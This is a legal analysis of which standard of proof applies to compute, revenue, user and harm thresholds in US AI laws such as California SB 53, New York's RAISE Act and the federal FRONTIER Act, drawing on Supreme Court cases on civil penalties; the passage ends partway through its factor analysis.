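# The standard of proof for compute, user and harm thresholds in AI regulation

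## What does a standard of proof decide?

A standard of proof is the degree of conviction that a judge, jury or agency must reach before treating a disputed fact as established. American law has three main ones. Under preponderance of the evidence, the ordinary civil standard, a fact is established once it is more likely true than not. Clear and convincing evidence requires that the fact be highly probable. Proof beyond reasonable doubt, which prosecutors must supply in criminal trials, is the most demanding. Several recent laws and bills on artificial intelligence tie duties or penalties to how many operations a developer used to train a model, how many people use it, or how much death and loss it could cause. A fact like these, on which a duty or the size of a penalty depends, is a threshold fact.

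Suppose a state law covers any developer that has trained a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (its training compute), and fines covered developers that fail to publish a safety plan. One developer has published no plan. The regulator estimates that the training run used 1.2 × 10^26 operations, based on the number of chips the company rented and how many weeks it kept them. The developer estimates 0.9 × 10^26 because, its engineers testify, many of those chips sat idle. Some of the logs are gone. After hearing both sides, the decision-maker thinks there is about a 70 percent chance that the true figure is above the threshold. The law then covers the developer if the standard is a preponderance of the evidence, but not if it is proof beyond reasonable doubt. Under clear and convincing evidence, the law probably doesn't cover the developer either, though no rule makes 70 percent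 too low.

Part of a dispute over a compute threshold may be about law rather than fact. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in a George Washington University law journal, there is no agreed standard for measuring training compute. Most estimates include only the final run of pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from a large general dataset, while the European Union's AI Act also counts later stages such as fine-tuning. Whether fine-tuning counts under a given statute is a question of law, which a court decides by interpreting the statute, without applying a standard of proof. The standard applies to the remaining question of how many qualifying operations took place.

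### Dividing the risk of error

A New York family court judge found that a 12-year-old boy had stolen $112 from a woman's pocketbook. The judge conceded that the evidence might not prove the theft beyond reasonable doubt, the standard for convicting an adult, but state law required only a preponderance of the evidence. The finding exposed the boy to as much as six years in an institution. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed it in *In re Winship* (1970). The Court held that due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure, forbids a criminal conviction without proof beyond reasonable doubt of "every fact necessary to constitute the crime", and it extended that protection to juveniles. Justice Brennan's majority opinion justified the high standard as a way to reduce the risk of mistaken convictions, since an accused person could lose both liberty and good name.

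Justice Harlan, concurring, explained why civil and criminal cases should have different standards of proof. A factfinder can only form a belief about what probably happened, and that belief will sometimes be wrong. A stricter standard makes factfinders less likely to find something that didn't happen but more likely to miss something that did, so anyone choosing a standard is also choosing which mistake to tolerate. Harlan thought neither mistake is generally worse in a private suit over money, so a preponderance standard fits. In a criminal trial, he thought, convicting an innocent person is far worse than letting a guilty one go.

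Nine years later, the U.S. Supreme Court adopted this reasoning in a majority opinion, *Addington v. Texas* (1979). Texas wanted to commit Frank Addington to a state mental hospital involuntarily and indefinitely. Chief Justice Burger wrote that a standard of proof serves "to allocate the risk of error between the litigants", and placed the three standards along a continuum. The parties share the risk about equally under a preponderance of the evidence, while society takes on almost all of it under proof beyond a reasonable doubt. Clear and convincing evidence falls between the two, and courts have used it for accusations of fraud, for deportation and for stripping people of citizenship.

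The Court chose the middle standard in Addington. A preponderance standard would have made the patient share the risk of error equally with the state, although the patient had much more to lose. The Court rejected reasonable doubt because psychiatric diagnosis is so uncertain that the state might never be able to meet that standard, and people who needed treatment would go without it. Burger contrasted such diagnoses with the "specific, knowable facts" of a criminal trial. Threshold facts in AI law include both kinds. The number of operations already performed is knowable in principle, even if the records are poor, but a forecast of the harm a model could cause is closer to a psychiatrist's prediction that a patient will be dangerous.

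Burger also acknowledged how little anyone knew about the standards' effect in practice. He cited no directly relevant studies of how jurors understand them, and assumed only that people probably understand the difference between a preponderance of the evidence and proof beyond a reasonable doubt better than they understand the intermediate standard, clear and convincing evidence.

### The cost of each mistake

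Harlan's comparison fits into a short formula. Let p be the probability that the disputed fact is true, F the cost of a wrongful finding, and M the cost of a wrongful failure to find. A decision-maker who finds the fact risks an expected cost of (1 − p) × F, and one who declines to find it risks p × M. Finding the fact is the cheaper course when p × M is larger than (1 − p) × F, which rearranges to:

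p > F / (F + M)

If a wrongful finding and a wrongful failure to make one are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5, which matches the preponderance standard. If a wrongful finding is ten times as bad, the threshold is 10/11, or about 0.91. The law professor John Kaplan published the rule in a 1968 article that Harlan cited in *Winship*; MIT OpenCourseWare's *Session 13* notes (2012) give Kaplan's version, the same formula with its terms rearranged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* reports readings of about 0.95 for reasonable doubt and 0.75 to 0.8 for clear and convincing evidence. Under the formula, those figures imply that a wrongful finding is 19 times as bad as a wrongful failure to make one for reasonable doubt, and three to four times as bad for clear and convincing evidence.

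Choosing values for F and M is harder. *Bayesian Decision Theory Can Guide Legal Factfinding* (Günther, 2026) derives the ratio of F to M from the punishment that an innocent defendant would suffer. If every three years in prison count as one unit of severity, a 30-year sentence for murder gives a ratio of ten and a threshold of 0.91, and lesser crimes get lower thresholds. Critics object that the simple rule counts only mistakes and ignores the value of correct decisions. The formula can accommodate this objection if F measures how much worse a wrongful finding is than a correct refusal to find, and M how much worse a wrongful refusal is than a correct finding, but then someone has to put a value on all four outcomes.

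The formula gives a slightly awkward result in the compute dispute. Suppose a finding only requires the developer to file a form, while a miss leaves a dangerous model unexamined. If the miss is three times as bad, the threshold drops to 0.25, and the decision-maker should find that the developer crossed the line even if it thinks the developer probably did not. Günther counts thresholds below one half as a defect in rival theories, and none of the three standards goes that low. A legislature that fears missed models more than needless paperwork would do better to lower the number in the statute or create a rebuttable presumption. Under such a presumption, once the regulator shows some other fact, such as the size of the computing cluster, the number is treated as exceeded unless the developer proves otherwise.

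The 0.91 threshold does not guarantee that ten guilty people will go free for each innocent person convicted, the ratio that the eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone made famous. *The Difference between Blackstone-Like Error Ratios and Probabilistic Standards of Proof* (DeKay, 1996) showed that the ratio of actual mistakes also depends on how many defendants are guilty and on how well juries distinguish the guilty from the innocent. If 1,000 cases each have a true probability of guilt of 0.95, a factfinder using the 0.91 threshold rules against every defendant, making about 50 wrongful findings and no mistaken acquittals.

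Louis Kaplow, a Harvard law professor and economist, argues that weighing the two mistakes against each other considers only what happens after the decision, as a doctor does when choosing a treatment. Legal sanctions are also largely meant to influence what people do beforehand. Their effect on an AI developer deciding whether to keep proper logs, or whether to stop a training run just short of 10^26, could matter more than the outcome of any single case.

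Evidence can make a fact probable and still seem inadequate. In a well-known puzzle that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, a bus injures a woman who cannot tell which company's bus it was, and 80 percent of the buses in town belong to one company. Few people think this statistic alone should be enough for her to win a lawsuit against that company, though 80 percent is well over half. A regulator would have the same trouble if its only evidence were that 80 percent of models with similar test scores took more than 10^26 operations to train. Some scholars answer that a decision-maker should lower the probability when a party offers suspiciously thin evidence. In a compute case, though, the evidence may be thin because the developer holds the logs.

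Courts decline to put percentages on the standards. Harlan called the phrases "quantitatively imprecise" and quoted the evidence scholar John Henry Wigmore's remark that nobody had yet found a way to measure the intensity of human belief. One federal appeals court said in 1988 that jurors need no definition of reasonable doubt, because attempts to define it only make it less clear. Kaplan explained the courts' silence by pointing out that telling jurors to convict at 99.5 percent would mean telling them to accept one wrongful conviction in 200. As DeKay records, the Supreme Court has never endorsed a particular ratio for weighing the two errors, and has never approved choosing the standard case by case. Lawmakers and judges set the standard in advance for a whole class of proceedings, so the formula is most useful as a guide for them, not as a calculation for jurors.

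### Proof, burden, production and review

The burden of proof determines which side loses if the evidence falls short of the standard. Legal texts often run the two ideas together. Section 115 of the California Evidence Code defines "burden of proof" as a party's obligation to establish "a requisite degree of belief", and also makes a preponderance of the evidence the default standard. Under section 500, each party must prove the facts essential to its own claim or defence. In *Schaffer v. Weast*, a special education case excerpted in JURIST's *Special education burden of proof ruling* (2005), the U.S. Supreme Court likewise began from the ordinary rule that plaintiffs bear the risk of failing to prove their claims, though it noted exceptions. In the compute dispute, the regulator would normally carry the burden, so the developer would win if the evidence left the decision-maker at exactly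 50 percent.

The duty to produce evidence is separate from the burden of persuasion. Section 110 of the California code defines it as the obligation to introduce enough evidence to avoid a ruling against oneself on an issue. Under section 550, this duty starts with the party that has the burden of proof, and after that it rests on whichever side would lose if no more evidence were introduced. Once the regulator has submitted rental records that point to 1.2 × 10^26, the developer must answer with evidence or lose. The burden of persuading the decision-maker stays with the regulator throughout. *Burdens*, a chapter in a California practice guide, explains that federal courts often use "burden of proof" for both duties, whereas California reserves it for persuasion.

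The standard a court later uses to review an agency's finding is the easiest to mistake for a standard of proof, partly because the federal Administrative Procedure Act uses the words "substantial evidence" for both. The U.S. Supreme Court distinguished the two in *Steadman v. SEC* (1981). The Securities and Exchange Commission had barred a mutual fund manager for life from working with investment advisers, and the manager argued that so severe a sanction required clear and convincing evidence. The Court held that Congress had chosen preponderance of the evidence as the standard for formal agency hearings of this kind. The agency must therefore weigh the evidence and decide which side it favors. A reviewing court asks only whether the record contains evidence that "a reasonable mind might accept as adequate" to support the conclusion, without weighing the evidence itself.

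The difference between those two tasks can decide a case. If the agency's decision-maker puts the probability that the developer crossed 10^26 at 55 percent and the reviewing judges would have put it at 45, the finding still stands as long as a reasonable person could have reached it. Where an agency acts without a formal hearing, courts generally ask whether its decision was arbitrary and capricious. Under *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm*, a 1983 Supreme Court decision, courts check that the agency examined the relevant data and gave a rational explanation connecting the facts to its choice. Neither form of review determines how sure the agency had to be when it made its decision.

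### What the number does in the statute

The harm done by a wrongful finding depends on what the threshold is used for. An extended version of the invented law shows three such uses. Its first clause applies only to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. This is a coverage threshold, which determines whether the law applies to a company at all. If the true figure is 0.9 × 10^26, the law did not require a safety plan from the developer, so there was no violation to punish.

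Suppose a second clause caps the fine at $1 million, but raises the cap to $10 million if the violation led to at least 50 deaths. The higher cap creates a penalty tier, a band of penalties that is available only once someone proves a further fact, here the death toll. An error about that fact could expose a company that committed a lesser violation to a maximum fine ten times the one the legislature meant for it, though it would not turn an innocent company into a violator. A dispute over whether the 50th death had some other cause could make a $9 million difference to the fine.

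A third clause directs whoever sets the fine to consider how many people were using the model. The number of users is a severity factor, which raises or lowers the penalty within an existing limit and has no threshold. If the regulator counts five million users and the developer counts four million, the fine might be $600,000 instead of $500,000, so an error in the estimate changes the fine roughly in proportion. Under a law that applied only to models with more than 4.5 million users, the same disagreement would be about whether the developer had any duties at all.

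## Which AI laws attach duties or penalties to compute, users or harm?

American lawmakers have mostly used compute, revenue and user thresholds to decide whom a law covers. California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law for developers whose models took more than 10^26 operations to train, and the main federal bill uses the same figure. Another California law applies to generative AI services with more than a million monthly users. The maximum penalty under these laws usually depends on other factors, such as whether the developer has broken the law before or how many days the violation lasted.

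| Law or bill | Coverage thresholds | Civil penalty, and what changes it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations; over $500 million in annual revenue for the heavier duties and for any penalty | Up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity | In force |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | More than 10^26 operations; over $500 million in annual revenue for the heavier duties | Up to $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | Enforceable from January 2027 |
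| Illinois SB 315 | More than 10^26 operations; a revenue test for large developers | Up to $3 million for later violations | Passed in 2026 |
| Texas Responsible AI Governance Act | No numerical threshold | $10,000 to $12,000 if curable, $80,000 to $200,000 if not | In force |
| California AI Transparency Act | More than 1 million monthly users | $5,000 per violation, with each day counted separately | Enacted |
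| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | More than 10^26 operations; two higher tiers based on revenue and AI spending | Up to $1 million per violation per day | In House committee, under revision |

### Laws for the largest models

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, was the first state law aimed specifically at the most advanced AI models. It covers any "frontier model", meaning a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes the original training run and any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other "material modifications" that the developer makes to an earlier model. A developer therefore can't stay under the threshold by leaving fine-tuning out of the count, though a court might have to decide which smaller changes are material.

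A company can also become a frontier developer by starting to train such a model, if it intends to use that much compute. Partway through a training run, a dispute could therefore be about how much compute the company plans to use. The state would learn more about that from budgets and chip reservations than from logs.

Revenue is a second coverage threshold. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a model and must report critical safety incidents. Only large ones must also publish and follow a safety framework, and only they are liable for the civil penalty. A company with $400 million in revenue that trains a model above the compute threshold must publish a transparency report, but the penalty section doesn't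 cover it if it fails to do so. To collect a penalty, the Attorney General would have to establish that the developer exceeded both the compute and revenue thresholds.

*California § 22757.15*, as reproduced by Counsel Stack (2025), sets a penalty "dependent upon the severity of the violation", up to $1 million per violation. Only the Attorney General can recover it, in a civil action. The statute doesn't list what makes a violation severe, so a court could reasonably look at how many people used the model or how long the developer hid an incident.

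The law also includes harm thresholds in its definition of catastrophic risk, set at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in property damage. These thresholds affect what a safety framework must cover and which incidents a developer must report, but they don't raise the cap on penalties. A large developer that fails to report an incident that killed 60 people faces the same $1 million maximum for that violation as one that fails to post a required document on its website, though the deaths would presumably increase the actual penalty.

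California's legislature knew it might be hard to prove that a developer meets its thresholds. By January 1, 2027, and every year after, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions. It must consider whether a developer can tell before training starts that the law will apply, how complicated that is to determine, and whether someone other than the developer can verify it. The legislature makes the final decision. An earlier draft would have let the Attorney General change the definitions by regulation, according to *California's SB 53*, an analysis by the Future of Privacy Forum, a Washington think tank.

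New York changed the developer threshold and penalties in its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act before the law took effect. As passed, the act applied its duties to developers that had spent at least $100 million on compute, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. A 2026 amendment replaced the spending test with California's $500 million revenue test and cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million. The law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* that the two states now use the same compute threshold for models and the same revenue threshold for large developers, which could make it easier for a company to comply in both.

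The change also makes the threshold easier to prove, whether or not the legislature intended that. A company's annual revenue appears in its accounts, while the cost of compute depends on the method of calculation. A developer that rents chips has invoices, but one that trains on its own chips has to decide how much of their purchase price, electricity and idle time to assign to each model. However, the revenue test leaves out a start-up that has raised and spent billions of dollars but sold very little.

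New York's $3 million maximum is a penalty tier because it applies only if the developer has violated the law before. The earlier violation may be simple to prove if a court has already ruled on it. It could be harder to prove if the Attorney General alleges two violations in one lawsuit and seeks the higher maximum for the second. The court would then have to decide whether the first violation happened, a question of fact, and whether the second counts as "subsequent", a question of law.

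A different penalty applies to large developers that operate in New York without filing a disclosure statement about their ownership and contact details. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can fine them $1,000 a day after notice and a hearing, without going to court. Both the office and a court may therefore have to determine whether a developer is above the thresholds. Apart from the thresholds, the law covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, and it exempts accredited universities doing academic research.

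Illinois passed SB 315 in 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* reported in June, when the bill was awaiting the governor's signature, that it had the same compute threshold as the California and New York laws, a revenue test for large developers, and penalties of up to $3 million for later violations. Illinois also requires large developers to hire independent auditors, whose records could be useful evidence in a dispute over a threshold. By September, Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, was counting Illinois among the states with frontier safety laws, according to a summary by her office cited in Saxena (2026), *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.

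SB 1047, a California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, capped penalties at 10 percent of the cost of the model's compute for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones. If the state had estimated that cost at $250 million and the developer at $200 million, the maximum penalty for a first violation would have been $25 million under the state's estimate and $20 million under the developer's. An error in the estimate would have changed the maximum penalty even if no one doubted that the law applied. No AI law now on the books in California, New York or Texas sets penalties this way.

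### Users and curable violations

The California AI Transparency Act (SB 942, passed in 2024) applies to providers of publicly accessible generative AI systems with more than 1 million monthly visitors or users. Providers must offer a free tool for detecting images, video and audio that their systems made, and embed information in that content about where it came from. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation.

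Above 1 million monthly users, the penalty doesn't grow with the size of the audience. A provider with 1.1 million users and one with 200 million owe the same $500,000 for a single violation that lasts 100 days, while a provider with 900,000 owes nothing. Because the penalty accumulates by the day, a provider whose count fell below 1 million for two months during a violation would have a reason to argue that it had no duties in those months.

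Utah considered a bill that would have combined compute, revenue and user thresholds. HB 286 would have applied to any developer whose model took more than 10^26 operations to train, and it reserved its strictest requirements for companies with annual revenue of $500 million or more. These large developers would also have needed a child protection plan for any chatbot with 1 million monthly users that minors could foreseeably reach. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the state Senate after the White House wrote to the Senate's majority leader opposing it. In a case over a missing child protection plan, the state would have had to prove that the developer met all three thresholds and that minors could foreseeably reach the chatbot.

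Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act applies to people who develop or deploy AI systems in the state, whatever their size, and prohibits certain uses, such as systems built to encourage self-harm. The Attorney General must give an alleged violator 60 days to fix the problem before suing. The penalty is $10,000 to $12,000 for each violation that the court finds curable and $80,000 to $200,000 for each one that it finds uncurable. A finding that a violation is uncurable therefore adds at least $68,000, even if the judge thinks it was a minor case of its kind. Curability may be harder to prove than a count of operations because it partly depends on whether a fix that never happened would have been possible.

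### The federal bills

The main federal proposal began as the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Trahan and Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, released in June 2026 and then split into 11 bills. They introduced the bill on the largest models, H.R. 9925, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), on July 23. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors.

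The bill has three levels of coverage. Any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a transparency report and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. A large developer is one that had more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI-related development spending over the previous 36 months. It must also publish a safety framework, undergo an annual audit and register with the Commerce Department. A very large developer had more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending over the same period. It must also hire a licensed auditor (an "independent verification organization") to continually assess whether its protections against catastrophic risk are adequate.

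These tests don't select the same companies as the state laws. Suppose two companies have each trained a model above the compute threshold. One earned $600 million last year and has spent $900 million on AI over three years, so it counts as large in California but not under the federal bill. The other, a start-up, earned $60 million over three years and spent $1.5 billion, so it counts as large under the federal bill but not in California.

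Spending will probably be harder to prove than revenue. The bill counts amounts "attributable to" AI development, training, fine-tuning, modification, security or evaluation, however the company treats them in its accounts. A cloud company that trains its own models in the same data centers it rents to customers would have to divide the costs, and the method it chose could affect whether its AI spending exceeds $1 billion.

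The bill's compute definition, like California's, includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run, but it also adds any "other substantial modification". Elsewhere the bill defines a substantial modification as a significant change in how a model is deployed, such as releasing its weights (the numbers a model learns in training) or adding a feature. Releasing weights uses no training compute, so it is unclear what a developer should count. The *Section-by-Section Summary* that Rep. Lori Trahan's office published in July 2026 describes the count as the original run and "any subsequent substantial modification", which doesn't clear this up. The bill's definition of a frontier developer also refers to the compute figure in "subsection (l)" of a section that has only numbered paragraphs. A court would probably treat that as a drafting error, but the point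 would still have to be argued.

A developer that violates the transparency and reporting section would face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and each day of a continuing violation would count separately. The bill lists no factors for setting the amount. A large developer would owe a fixed $10,000 for each day it operates without registering. Federal prosecutors could sue for these penalties, as could state attorneys general who opt in.

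Daily penalties make when a developer crossed a threshold almost as important as whether it did. After the law's first year, a company would have 90 days from the day it first qualified as a large developer to publish its safety framework. Suppose the government calculates that the company passed $1 billion in spending on March 1, and the company says it was May 1. If the framework is late, those 61 days could raise the maximum penalty by $61 million, at $1 million a day. California's law has no comparable daily rule, and a court there might treat the whole delay as one violation with a $1 million cap. The Future of Privacy Forum thought the same daily language in the June draft might be more lenient than the state laws, because it might limit a continuing violation to $1 million a day where a state could count several violations on the same day. That may matter when a developer breaks several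 rules at once, but the federal rule looks much harsher for a single missing document.

The Commerce Department could raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation but could not lower them. If developers learn to build dangerous models with fewer than 10^26 operations, Congress would have to lower the compute threshold. Any increase would apply only to later obligations, so a developer could not use it to avoid penalties for an earlier violation.

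Congress has not passed the bill. Obernolte told a conference in September that he hoped for a committee hearing in November. On November 19, Trahan released a section-by-section summary of a revised version. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported ten days later that the full text was still unavailable. The bill as introduced would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which covers most of what the California, New York and Illinois laws do. The revised version would preserve state laws that are more protective than the federal one. A developer could then have to track both the federal spending tests and the state revenue tests.

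The bill may also lose its Republican co-author, Obernolte, over the revision. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that he had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan may go ahead without him. The December 1 article also notes that Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November. If the bill has not become law when the current Congress ends in early January, it will lapse and the sponsors would have to introduce a new version.

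The same deadline applies to H.R. 9917, the AI Kill Switch Act, which uses a test of $100 million in compute costs. Like the compute-cost test New York abandoned, it leaves room for argument about whose prices to use and which costs to include.

### Where the texts mention a standard of proof

SB 53 doesn't specify a standard of proof in its penalty section, and the FRONTIER Act doesn't specify one in its penalties for breaking its transparency, registration and verification rules. Both texts set standards for other disputes.

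California's SB 53 states its standards of proof in the part that protects whistleblowers. An employee who sues a developer for retaliation must prove by a preponderance of the evidence that conduct the law prohibits contributed to the company's action against them. The company must then show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway, for legitimate reasons. A judge can order temporary relief on a lower standard, "reasonable cause" to believe a violation occurred. But these protections apply only to employees of frontier developers, so an employee may first have to show that the company trained a model above the compute threshold, and the section states no standard of proof for that.

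The highest standard of proof stated in the FRONTIER Act applies to lawsuits against auditors. A licensed auditor would be immune from most lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed. A victim could sue over a death or serious injury, but would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that the auditor's willful misconduct caused it. For an emergency order to suspend or restrict a model, the government would have to show in an expedited hearing that "adequate evidence" supports the order. The bill doesn't define that phrase.

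Other phrases in the bill could be mistaken for standards of proof. For example, a developer must report an incident within 72 hours of learning facts that support a "reasonable belief" that it happened. That phrase sets how sure the developer must be before its duty to report begins. A court deciding whether to fine the developer for reporting late would still need a standard of proof for what the developer knew and when.

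The text would give a developer little support in arguing that a penalty of $1 million a day is serious enough to require clear and convincing evidence. It uses that standard to protect auditors from private lawsuits but omits it from the penalties for developers a few paragraphs earlier. Courts often treat such a difference as deliberate, though it is weaker evidence when the subjects are so different, and Congress may simply have assumed that judges would apply the usual rule.

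In California, a court would start from the Evidence Code's default standard of proof, preponderance of the evidence. The FRONTIER Act has no such default. *Steadman* doesn't settle the standard either, because it concerned formal agency hearings, and the government would have to sue in court to collect the Act's penalties. A federal judge would have to take the standard from earlier civil penalty cases.

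## Can a civil penalty rest on a preponderance of the evidence?

When a government sues for a civil penalty and the statute names no standard of proof, American courts normally require only a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that the violation more likely than not happened. The most recent authority is the Supreme Court's *E.M.D. Sales, Inc. v. Carrera* (2025), a dispute over overtime pay. Federal law exempts outside salesmen from overtime, and the lower courts had required the company to prove by clear and convincing evidence that its sales representatives qualified. A unanimous Court held that a preponderance was enough. Justice Kavanaugh wrote that this was already the default standard in American civil litigation when Congress passed the wage law in 1938, and that it still is.

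Kavanaugh listed three situations in which the Court has required more than a preponderance. A statute may set a higher standard. The Constitution may demand one, as it does before a state commits someone to a mental hospital (the *Addington* case) or ends a parent's rights over a child, and in some libel suits. The Court has also required more in rare cases where the government seeks action against an individual that is "more dramatic than entering an award of money damages", such as taking away citizenship. A fine under SB 53 or the FRONTIER Act doesn't fit easily into any of the three. Neither text sets a higher standard for penalties against developers, the constitutional cases protected liberty, family and speech, and courts order people to pay money every day. The Court has even kept the preponderance standard for triple damages in patent cases, which can give a patent owner far more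 than it lost.

The sales representatives also argued that the company should face a higher standard because it controlled much of the evidence. The Court answered that employers hold most of the evidence in discrimination cases too, and the ordinary standard applies there. A regulator who sought a higher standard because a developer had all the compute logs could expect a similar answer. The regulator might persuade a judge to draw conclusions from missing records, but not to change the standard.

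### The civil penalty cases

The opinion cites one civil penalty suit, the Supreme Court's *United States v. Regan* (1914). Congress had made it a misdemeanor to help bring foreign contract laborers into the country, and had separately allowed the government to sue violators for $1,000 per offense. The trial judge told the jury to require proof beyond reasonable doubt, and an appeals court approved. The Supreme Court reversed. It reasoned that Congress may enforce a money penalty through a criminal prosecution or a civil suit, and that if the government sues, the ordinary civil rules apply unless Congress directs otherwise. Under those rules, a jury decides by a "reasonable preponderance of the evidence", even if the defendant's conduct was also a crime.

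A federal district court in Oregon had already applied the rule to a tax penalty in 1869, in *United States v. Brown*.

An AI developer could try to distinguish *Regan* in two ways, but neither is strong. First, the Court relied partly on the wording of the immigration statute, which allowed the government to recover the penalty in the same way as a debt. SB 53 instead provides for recovery "in a civil action", but that seems to have the same effect. Second, the developer could point to the size of the penalty, since $1 million is far more than $1,000 was even in 1914. But Regan was accused of a misdemeanor, and the government still didn't need to prove it beyond reasonable doubt in a civil suit. It is hard to see why the government would need to meet that standard when a developer fails to publish a safety framework, which is not a crime under SB 53.

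A defendant can win a criminal trial and still lose a civil penalty suit over the same conduct, because the standards of proof differ. In *Helvering v. Mitchell* (1938), a jury had acquitted Mitchell of willfully trying to evade tax, but the Supreme Court still allowed the government to seek a 50 percent civil penalty. The acquittal showed only that the evidence had left a reasonable doubt, not that Mitchell was innocent. If a criminal case ever depended on a disputed compute figure, a jury could think it 70 percent likely that the developer passed 10^26 operations and acquit, and the government could still collect a civil penalty on the same estimate.

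For agencies that impose sanctions themselves, the main federal authority is *Steadman v. SEC*, which involved a mutual fund manager barred for life. The Court upheld the preponderance standard, relying partly on a 1946 House report according to which agencies must weigh conflicting evidence and decide "in accordance with the preponderance." It refused to consider whether Congress had chosen the standard wisely. The manager did not argue that the Constitution required a higher standard, so the case doesn't settle that question.

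A paper prepared for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission cited the ruling as support for suspending and revoking nuclear licenses on a preponderance of the evidence. That is some indication that high stakes alone don't raise the standard, though losing a license is a different sanction from paying a fine.

### When a civil penalty is really criminal

A legislature can't avoid the protections of a criminal trial just by calling a punishment civil. If a court decided that an AI penalty was criminal in substance, the state would have to prove the violation beyond reasonable doubt, and under *Apprendi v. New Jersey* (2000) a jury would also have to find any fact that raised the maximum penalty.

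The modern test comes from a case about an oil spill. In 1975 oil escaped from a drilling site that L. O. Ward leased near Enid, Oklahoma, and reached a creek. Ward reported the spill, as federal law required, and the Coast Guard imposed a $500 penalty. Ward argued that the penalty was really criminal and that the compulsory report therefore violated the constitutional privilege against self-incrimination. An AI developer could be in much the same position if a state penalized it over a safety incident it was legally required to report.

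In *United States v. Ward* (1980), the Supreme Court first asked whether Congress meant the penalty to be civil. It found that Congress clearly did, because the words "civil penalty" came immediately after a subsection containing criminal penalties. The Court then asked whether the scheme was so punitive in purpose or effect that it defeated that intention. Showing this required "the clearest proof", which Ward didn't have. According to the Environmental Law Reporter (1979), a trial judge had earlier found a $10,000 penalty under a previous version of the law inherently punitive, but an appeals court reversed the decision.

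To answer the second question, courts use seven factors from the Supreme Court's decision in *Kennedy v. Mendoza-Martinez* (1963). They ask whether the sanction restrains the person, whether it has historically been treated as punishment, whether it applies only to someone who knew of the wrongdoing, whether it serves retribution and deterrence, whether the conduct is already a crime, whether the sanction has some other purpose, and whether it is excessive for that purpose. The case concerned laws that automatically took citizenship from Americans who left the country to avoid the draft. The Court held that this was punishment and required a criminal trial. It hardly needed the factors to reach this result, because Congress had described an 1865 forerunner of the laws as a penalty for a crime.

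The Supreme Court's *Hudson v. United States* (1997) shows how hard it is for a defendant to win on these factors. The Comptroller of the Currency, a federal bank regulator, alleged that three Oklahoma bankers had arranged illegal loans that cost two small banks almost $900,000. It proposed fines of $100,000 for one and $50,000 for each of the others, but all three settled for between $12,500 and $16,500 and agreed to stay out of banking. When prosecutors later indicted them over the same loans, the bankers argued that a trial would violate the ban on punishing someone twice for the same offense. The Court found that both the fines and the banking ban were civil.

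*Hudson* also rejected a test that would have helped a developer facing an enormous fine. In 1989 the Court had ruled for Irwin Halper, who had overcharged Medicare by $585 across 65 claims and faced a civil penalty of $130,000 on top of a prison sentence. That ruling depended on how far the actual penalty exceeded the harm. *Hudson* told courts to examine the statute "on its face" instead, partly because they can't apply a test based on the actual penalty until the trial is over. That objection is even stronger for a standard of proof, because a judge has to tell the jury how sure it must be before anyone knows how large the fine will be.

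### The seven factors applied to AI penalties

California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53, 2025) labels its penalty civil and provides for a civil action to recover it, so the state would easily win on the first question from *Ward*. The FRONTIER Act also uses the civil label. A company challenging either penalty would therefore need the clearest proof that the factors favor it.

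The first two factors, restraint and history, favor the government under both laws. A money penalty doesn't restrain anyone in the relevant sense. In *Hudson*, the Court found that even a banking ban was not such a restraint, because it compared the ban with imprisonment. The Court also observed that the federal government has collected money through civil proceedings since the revenue law of 1789.

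The third factor, whether the penalty requires knowledge of wrongdoing, also favors the government, although some provisions take a company's knowledge or good faith into account. A company that fails to post its framework violates SB 53 whether it forgot or hid the framework. The law's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk exempts statements that were both reasonable and made in good faith, so an honest but careless company could still be liable. The federal bill's 72-hour reporting period begins only when the developer learns certain facts, but a developer that then missed the deadline through disorganization would still owe a penalty. In *Hudson*, the regulator had to consider the bankers' good faith when it set the fines, but the Court thought this irrelevant because the law allowed a fine without bad faith.

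The fourth factor, retribution and deterrence, is the first to help the company. Both penalties are meant to deter, and a penalty that rises with the severity of the violation, as California's does, somewhat resembles a criminal sentence. But the oil spill law also required officials to consider the gravity of the violation. *Hudson* acknowledged that every civil penalty deters to some extent, and held that this doesn't make it criminal. The company could reply that Ward's $500 went into a fund for cleaning up oil spills, which made the penalty more like compensation. SB 53's penalty section creates no such fund, and the state can collect without showing that the violation caused anyone a loss.

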